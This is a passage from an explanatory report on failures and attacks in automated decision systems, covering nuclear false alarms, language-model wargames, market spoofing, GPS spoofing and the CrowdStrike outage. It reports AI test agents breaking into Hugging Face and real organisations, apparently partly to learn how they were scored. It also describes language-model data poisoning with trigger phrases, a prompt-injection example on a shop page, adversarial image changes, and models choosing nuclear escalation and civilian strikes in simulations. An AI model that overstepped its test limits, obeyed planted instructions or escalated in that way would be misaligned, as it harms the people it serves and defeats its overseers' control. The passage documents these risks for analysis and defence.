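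Authorities know little about how much firms' AI systems already have in common. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, about twice the share in 2022, and the three most common suppliers of models made up 44 percent of those that firms named. Supplier shares are an imperfect measure of similarity, because banks with the same supplier may use its model for quite different tasks, and models from different suppliers may be trained on much the same text. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked consistent data on which firms depend on which suppliers.

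## Automated warning and the risk of escalation to nuclear war

During the 2010 crash an exchange could stop trading for five seconds, but nobody can impose a pause on two nuclear-armed states. The time they have to respond depends on a missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes between Russia and the United States and perhaps 10 to 15 minutes from a submarine near the coast. Software handles much of the warning process in the first few minutes.

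### From a launch to a leader's decision

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radars track the missile later in its flight. Computers use these signals to estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land. At NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, officers then judge whether the sensors are working and whether the attack is real. If they cannot rule an attack out, commanders hold a conference call and add more senior people, up to the president, as the threat looks more serious. The table gives approximate times, from unclassified accounts, for the US response to a missile fired from Russia.

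| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Satellites detect the launch |
| 1 to 4 | Computers estimate the attack's size and direction, and officers assess it |
| 4 to 8 | Commanders confer and reach the president |
| 8 to 20 | The president hears the options and decides, while radars begin to pick up the missiles |
| 20 to 25 | Crews receive the order and fire |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

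The president can wait until warheads land, but by then they may have destroyed the missile silos or cut off the government. Firing before they land, which strategists call launch on warning, avoids that loss but depends entirely on the warning being right. Real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false, for the same reason that most of a targeting program's flags are wrong when targets are scarce. An October 1980 US Senate report listed 3,703 routine alarms over 18 months and another 147 that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks.

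### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On the morning of 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack somehow entered the live warning system. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

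In the early hours of 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, a larger number. Bomber crews started their engines. The screens then cleared, and later showed missiles from Soviet silos, while screens at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines. Officers distrusted the reports because the displays contradicted one another, the missile counts did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the sensors had again detected nothing. NORAD's computers tested their communication lines by constantly sending messages formatted like real warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The same chip caused another false alarm three days later.

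Both American errors arose between the sensors and the screens, so officers could check whether an attack was real by going back to the sensors. Stanislav Petrov did not have that option on 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very tense.

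Staff who watched the satellite's images saw no missile, but the light made the images hard to read. Ground radars could not confirm an attack until the missiles rose above the horizon many minutes later. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system, though he put the odds that he was right at only about even. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust. Much of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a warning from Petrov would have been enough to cause a launch, because Petrov's superiors would have looked for radar confirmation.

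### What the false alarms cannot show

These cases, often cited as proof that a human must stay in the loop, are good evidence that people can stop a false alarm when they have a few minutes and a reason to doubt it. But there has never been a true alarm, so an officer who dismissed every alarm out of habit would have the same record as one with excellent judgement, and the cases are no evidence of how people would respond to a true one.

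Three cases are also very few. If people mishandled serious alarms half the time, they would still get all three right one time in eight. The list is also biased toward alarms that were handled safely, because a nuclear war would have left few people to study the alarm that caused it.

Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm would have misled him if the United States had fired only a few missiles first, for instance at Soviet leaders or the warning centres. The best-known ambiguous case came on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar detected a real rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had given advance notice, but it had not reached the radar crews. Officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase and followed the rocket for several minutes. They handled the incident well, but the evidence was no longer ambiguous once they could see that the rocket was heading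 away from Russia.

Engineers could also have automated some of the checks that worked. A program can require satellites and radars to agree before it raises an alarm, and the 1980 system could have compared the number of missiles on the screens with the number the sensors had detected. The officers' sense that a display was behaving oddly is harder to turn into a rule, because the programmer would have to foresee the odd behavior.

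### Perimeter and the pressure to fire early

In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed or cut off its leaders. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later described its main steps. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. Sensors then look for the light, radiation and shock waves of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while other equipment checks whether the communication lines to the General Staff still work. If the sensors detect explosions and the lines are down, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast the order to fire as they fly over the country.

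Designers also considered a version that would have removed the officers, but by Yarynich's account the Soviet military rejected it. Perimeter therefore automates the detection of an attack and the transfer of authority, and leaves the last step to people. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service.

Defenders of Perimeter argue that it makes a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a reason to fire on an uncertain warning, while one who is sure of retaliation can wait. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *W* the harm of firing on a false one, *R* the value the leader places on retaliating, and *r* the chance of still being able to retaliate after waiting. Firing early has the higher expected value when *p*(1 − *r*)*R* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

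*p* > *W*/(*W* + (1 − *r*)*R*)

If *W* and *R* are equal and *r* is 20 percent, the leader fires at any *p* above 56 percent. If Perimeter raises *r* to 90 percent, the threshold rises to 91 percent. (The values are invented, and a leader who sees no point in retaliation after deterrence has failed would set *R* at zero and never fire.)

The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the new ways the system can fail. Leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis, when a conventional attack or a technical fault is most likely to cut communications. The final decision would then fall to junior officers who have lost contact with everyone better informed. Submarines that an enemy cannot find also raise *r*, without any automatic transfer of authority.

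The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but not deter American ones. A government that announced such a system might gain more from it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. That gives states a motive to delegate even if doing so makes an accident more likely.

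### When both sides rely on machines

One side can mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. In November 1979, American aircraft took off in response to a false alarm, and a Soviet observer could have thought the United States was preparing to strike. A few days later, Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Jimmy Carter about the false alarm. If both governments used software to interpret such signs, the two programs could raise each other's alert levels, as the booksellers' programs raised each other's prices.

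In 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored the risk of escalation in a wargame, where players take the roles of decision-makers in a fictional conflict. Several countries in the game had autonomous forces, whose speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game can illustrate how this happens but not how often it would.

Militaries are closer to using automated advice than automated retaliation. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), Thunderforge, a US programme that began in 2025, aims to use language models to draft operations plans and wargame possible courses of action for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Researchers have therefore begun running wargames with language models as the players.

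### Language models as players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which eight fictional nations, all played by the same language model, interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model summarised the consequences. Each of five models played ten games from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral scenario. Even in the neutral scenario, some nations had the goal of changing the world order.

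All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Military capacity rose in every scenario. The table gives the results for the neutral scenario.

| Model | Share of actions that were nuclear | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

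GPT-4-Base had not been trained on human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm, and companies do not sell such a model as a finished product. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this training matters a great deal, but GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had also received it and still occasionally used nuclear weapons.

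Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts to play a wargame in 48 teams, set during a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Models then played the same game by simulating whole teams. The game had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

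GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The study's findings are mixed, although Payne cites it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. The models were more willing than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting.

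The simulated discussions were poor, with short statements and little disagreement. The choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath. A planner would have learned very little from these models about how a particular group of leaders would behave.

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

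At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely crossed the nuclear threshold and lost every game against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent of its games against other models.

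All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, according to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum, but some footnotes describe the maximum as GPT-5.2's own choice.

A model that avoided nuclear weapons could still recommend unlawful attacks. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to see whether they attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. All three did, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90. The strikes also became more harmful as a crisis went on, with their average civilian casualty value rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

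### Prompts, scenarios and unfielded models

Critics argue that these results depend heavily on how researchers set up the models. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

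Their experiment shows that users can influence escalation with little effort, at least in one model. But the score did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a model could have scored low by conceding everything. A commander has other goals besides avoiding escalation, and may not give the instruction that worked best. In the Taiwan Strait game, Lamparth and colleagues gave the models three presidential priorities: protect US service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these priorities than without them, perhaps because it gave more weight to the first two.

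The scenarios are artificial, and the rules of Payne's game favoured escalation, because the side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The leaders' profiles also resembled those of Cold War leaders, and one described a risk-taker known for dramatic gestures. Payne replies that every model played both sides and that the models behaved very differently under the same conditions, so the setting did not dictate their choices. This is a fair answer to the claim that the models were merely acting out the Cold War. But the rules may still have pushed all three models toward nuclear use, so the 95 percent figure is a poor guide to other crises.

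*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using real countries and asking for a single decision, with no score to win. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of responses, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

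Part of the difference between these figures and Payne's comes from the number of decisions in his games, which averaged almost 16 turns with two players. If the chance of nuclear use were 2 percent at each decision, the chance of at least one use over 30 independent decisions would be about 45 percent. The rest of the difference probably reflects the rules, the deadlines and the models' reactions to each other.

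The same models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent some answers were nuclear and others were not. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so a lower setting would probably have produced more agreement. But agreement does not prove good judgement, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

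Nobody has published a comparable test of a system that a military has set up for crisis advice. Such a system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and could behave better or worse than the models in these studies. Newer versions have since replaced most of those models. Rivera and colleagues argue that military users would also give a model goals and historical background, much as the researchers did. That makes the experiments relevant, but they cannot provide a probability of nuclear war. They do show that the choice of model, the wording and the deadline can each change the advice, so a military would have to test its own system under all the conditions in which it plans to use it.

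### Promises to keep nuclear decisions human

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made similar statements. India repeated its position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

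These are political statements, and a later leader can abandon them without breaking a treaty. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perimeter could satisfy a promise like that, because it has officers in the bunker. The American policy, which the Trump administration reaffirmed in October 2025, is broader. It requires a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. "Informing" matters because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from the machines that supplied the information. But the policy does not define which actions are critical, so it might not cover a language model that summarises intelligence for an adviser.

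Congress stated in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The section's title describes it as a "sense of Congress", which normally expresses a view without creating an enforceable duty. A stricter bill from 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, lapsed without becoming law. In February 2026 a senior defence official told the Washington Post that the department was not considering any policy to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

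Most of the nuclear powers have resisted a common rule on human control at the United Nations. In late 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Four of the nine had themselves promised human control, though most of their promises were narrower than the resolution, which covers whole command systems. The resolution is not binding.

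By late 2026 no treaty required human control of nuclear weapons, and states had no agreed method for checking each other's software. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, where members could have adopted a joint position, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Separate talks on conventional autonomous weapons produced only a November pledge to hold further discussions within two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

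## How attackers and faulty software corrupt automated decisions

A faulty chip caused the nuclear false alarm of June 1980, but an enemy with access to the same communication line could have caused one deliberately. Attackers can interfere at every step of an automated decision, from the input data to the software that carries it out. They can often falsify the outside information a system relies on without breaking into the system itself.

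### False news, false orders and false positions

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) reports that the Dow Jones index fell 143.5 points, or about 1 percent, and the companies in the S&P 500 lost more than $136 billion in value. AP and the White House soon denied the report, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen.

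Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that many of the sellers after the hackers' false tweet were programs that scan news and social media and trade on what they find. The hackers had not touched any trading system, and Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* points out that the programs worked as designed.

Joe Saluzzi, a trader and critic of high-speed trading, said that people would not have reacted this way. A careful person might have looked at AP's own news wire, which never carried the story, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. Programmers could build in the same check, but a fund may lose money by waiting for it. Suppose that true news of this kind cuts prices by 5 percent. A program that sells at once avoids the whole loss, while one that waits a minute for confirmation avoids only 1 point of it. If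 the news is false, selling at once costs 1 percent, because the program sells low and buys back after the recovery. Let *q* be the probability that the report is true. Selling at once is better when

4*q* > 1 − *q*

which means when *q* is above 20 percent. The fund may therefore do well to sell on a report that it thinks is probably false, and the calculation leaves out what its selling costs everyone else.

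A trader can also plant false information in the exchange's own data by placing orders he intends to cancel, which is called spoofing. Many programs compare the quantity that others are offering to buy, *B*, with the quantity they are offering to sell, *S*, using a simple measure of imbalance such as (*B* − *S*)/(*B* + *S*). With 1,000 contracts on each side, the measure is zero. If a spoofer adds sell orders for 600 contracts, it drops to −0.23, and a program may treat this as a sign that the price is about to fall. The program sells, the price falls, and the spoofer buys at the lower price and cancels his sell orders.

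Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, used a program to automate it. The program routinely placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16*. This distance protected Sarao because other traders were unlikely to accept the orders, but it probably also weakened the deception. According to Treasury & Risk (2015), his orders on the day of the 2010 crash totaled about $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders, and the program replaced or modified them 19,000 times. The CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* alleged that these orders contributed to the conditions for the crash, though later research found it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused it.

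James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, oversaw the agency's report on the crash. Investigators had months to study records that a trading program reads in a fraction of a second. Moser said they had the exchange's entire order book but did not look for spoofing because they had not thought of it.

False signals can make a satellite navigation receiver report the wrong position. The receiver works out where it is from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites, and a timing error of a millionth of a second puts the measured distance to a satellite off by about 300 metres. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and most civilian receivers do not verify who sent them, so a nearby transmitter can replace them with stronger imitations. In June 2017, receivers on at least 20 ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport.

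The crews noticed that error at once. A slower shift is much harder to detect. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas sent false signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with its captain's permission. The reported position moved gradually, and no alarm sounded. The yacht appeared to be drifting off course, so the crew steered to correct it and took it off its true course. A drone or missile can check its satellite position against its own motion sensors, which need no outside signal. But the sensors' errors grow over time, so a gradual deception can still go undetected.

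### Poisoned training data and altered images

An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. The result may be a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts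 as it learns. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

Models of every size learned from 250 planted documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were just as vulnerable, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the roughly 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in their training data, or 0.00016 percent. If the attacker had needed 0.1 percent of the data, as one earlier study assumed, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

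A model that produces gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the result may not hold for the largest commercial models, because the experiment tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also trained a finished model further to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Another backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened it. They did not test a backdoor that changes a recommendation about a target or a loan, but nothing in their experiments suggests that one would need far more poisoned documents. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

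Lenders and card companies also retrain models on their customers' behaviour. People planning fraud can therefore supply training examples simply by being customers.

An attacker who leaves the training data alone can still alter what the model sees. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. It turns the total, *z*, into a probability that the picture shows a tank:

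*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

A simple image detector might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, add the results to get a total, *z*, and use the logistic function to convert *z* into the probability that an object is present. If *z* is 2.2, the probability is 90 percent. Suppose the weights average 0.05 in size, ignoring sign, and an attacker who knows them makes every pixel brighter or darker by 1 percent of the full range, always in the direction that lowers *z*. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5, and the probability drops to about 6 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving *z* by only about 0.05. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this effect to explain why image models fail on pictures that look unchanged to a person. Real detectors are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in much the same way.

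An army can't usually edit its enemy's satellite images, so it has to change the object itself in a way that works from different angles and in different light. In 2018 a team led by Kevin Eykholt put stickers on a stop sign and got a model to read it as a speed-limit sign in most test photographs. A person would still have seen a stop sign. Older forms of deception work on people as well. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden decoys of rocket launchers, and its officials said Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at them.

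A person who examines every flagged picture can catch the detector's mistake when stickers make it classify a bus as a launcher. This check does not help when stickers make a launcher look like a bus to the detector, because the software does not flag the picture and nobody examines it.

### Text that an AI agent takes for a command

A language model does not separate commands from data as firmly as conventional software can. A banking program, for example, stores whatever a customer types in the message field as text. A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and any web page or email it opens as one sequence of tokens, and a sentence in the web page can affect its next action just as the user's request does. Attackers can exploit this by placing instructions in material the model will read, which is called prompt injection.

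Developers train models to prioritize the user's commands and ignore commands from other sources. This training makes attacks that plant commands in those sources fail more often, but models may still follow them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers might never fully prevent such attacks.

In the earlier shopping example, an agent overpaid for headphones without breaking its mandate. A shop could cause this deliberately by writing on its page, for AI agents to read, that the buyer has already approved the expensive pair. Even if the trick worked on only 1 percent of agents, 50,000 agents reading the page would make 500 such purchases. A spending limit enforced by ordinary code keeps each loss small, which is a good reason for not relying on the model to enforce it. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account could do far more harm.

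Agents have also exceeded their permissions without any attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Testers rely on technical barriers to confine such agents, so if a barrier is faulty, the agents can attack real systems before anyone reviews their actions.

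### The CrowdStrike update

Security software is a useful target for attackers because it has deep access to the computers it protects and its maker can change it remotely. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused much more visible damage.

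CrowdStrike's sensor program watches a computer for signs of attack and can block attacks. To keep up with new methods of attack, the company sends frequent automatic updates that tell the sensor what to look for. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of update with 21 fields, but the code that fed data to the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

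The mistake had no effect for five months because the 21st field contained a wildcard in testing and in the first updates. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* quotes the company as saying this was partly why its tests missed the mismatch.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out an update that required a specific value in the 21st field. A checking program should have rejected the update but had a bug. CrowdStrike (2024) explained that it had relied on the March tests, the checking program and the success of earlier updates when it released this one. The sensors looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list into unrelated memory, and crashed. Because the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

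CrowdStrike released the update to all customers at once. Customers could delay new versions of its sensor software but not updates of this kind. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had gone down by then. Many crashed at every restart before they could receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

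CrowdStrike's staff were wrong to treat the earlier successes as evidence about the July update, because none of the earlier updates had used the faulty field. The company has since corrected the checking program and hired two outside firms to review its work, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024). It also began releasing these updates in stages.

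Releasing an update in stages delays protection for most customers. Suppose that one update in 5,000 is faulty and would crash 8.5 million machines if sent to all of them at once. If the company first sends each update to 1 percent of the machines and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, a faulty update crashes only 85,000. On average, the delay saves about 1,680 machines per update (8,415,000/5,000). If a crashed machine and a hacked one are equally bad, the delay is worthwhile unless it lets attackers into more than 1,680 machines per update. That may happen with a fast-spreading attack, but it is unlikely with a routine update.

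### Why defenders automate anyway

On average, attackers now exploit new software flaws within about 5 days, while organisations take 252 days to fix them, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, a US health official puts the average time to fix a flaw at 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. The two sources evidently measure different things, but by either measure attackers have plenty of time. In 2017 hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax through a flaw for which a patch had been available for about two months, and exposed the personal data of more than 145 million people.

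Automatic blocking can act in seconds, but its errors also cause damage. Cutting one laptop off the network for an hour does little harm, so a company can set a low threshold for it. A hospital needs a much higher threshold before software disconnects the system that dispenses medicines. An attacker can also exploit the defence. If a bank locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the account name may be able to lock out its owner.

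Automated patching is newer. From 2023 to 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that found and patched software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes systems that used language models on real software projects written in C and Java, and lists their remaining limitations. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch.

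DARPA reports that 86 percent of the planted flaws were found, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier, and 68 percent were patched, up from 25 percent. These percentages are consistent with a total of 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70, which lowers them to 77 and 61 percent.

The systems found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the 6 in C, CyberScoop reports. DARPA's figure of $152 per task understates the cost of finding each different flaw, because the agency counted every team's success separately, even when several teams found the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real, which is still cheap if the flaw is serious.

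The same skills help attackers. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete by themselves had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been 8 months. The change raised the implied growth rate from about 2.8 times a year to almost 6 times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

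AISI also ran models on simulated networks. Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10. The models began with access to the network, so the results don't measure how hard it is to break in. They are still good evidence that a defender who needs a person to approve every block will often be too slow once an attacker is inside.

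Even a patch that is found quickly may be slow to install. One US weapons programme is supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch can take months because a change to one component may affect others. Testing matters more for an aircraft than for an email server, because an update that makes the aircraft's software fail could kill the crew.

### Weapons, and what an approver would notice

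The figures on weapons patches come from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The GAO reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 in which Pentagon teams attacked American weapons under development. In nearly every system they tested, the teams found flaws that could stop the weapon from doing its job, and they mostly used simple methods. One pair of testers gained access to a system in an hour and full control in a day.

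The most troubling test for anyone who relies on a human approver was one in which the attackers took over the operators' terminals. The attackers could watch the operators' screens and manipulate the system at the same time. An operator might then approve a strike on a target that an intruder had moved on the map. All the evidence on the screen would support the strike, so the operator's mistake would not be automation bias.

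Operators also missed attacks that left visible signs. When one team forced a system to restart, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system correctly detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red and therefore didn't show when an attack was under way. People had stopped paying attention to it.

These tests are old, and developers may have fixed many of the flaws before the weapons entered service, but one programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. The tests may have understated the danger, because most lasted days or weeks and an enemy could spend years on an attack.

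In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), only 4 of 19 rapid-development programmes had completed, or planned to complete, key cybersecurity assessments before moving to their next stage, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office that oversees weapons testing, leaving some staff to cover programmes outside their expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

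To notice a corrupted decision, an approver mostly needs evidence that the attacker has not touched and enough time to look at it. The judgements in the table are rough and assume an attentive approver.

| What has gone wrong | Would an approver notice? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False news report | Quite possibly, with a few minutes to check | A second news source |
| Spoofed orders | Very rarely in time | An account's history of cancellations |
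| Slowly shifting position | Probably not | Radar, landmarks or motion sensors |
| Altered object that the model flags | Often, from the picture | A different kind of sensor |
| Altered object that the model misses | No, because it never reaches the screen | Spot checks of unflagged images |
| Backdoor in the model | Only if the output is absurd | A model trained on different data |
| Command hidden in a web page | Sometimes, if the resulting action looks odd | The text that the agent read |
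| Intruder in control of the display | Almost never | Contact with the original source |

The checks in the last column take time, and they work only if the second source is independent of the first, as the satellite and radar stations were in the false alarm of 1979. A loan officer who doubts an applicant's stated salary can call the employer, but she should look up the number herself. If she takes it from the application, the person who answers may be the applicant's accomplice.

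## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A loan officer with sound evidence can still accept a wrong recommendation from software or reject a right one. Her review makes decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she adds, which depends partly on how accurate the software already is.

Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

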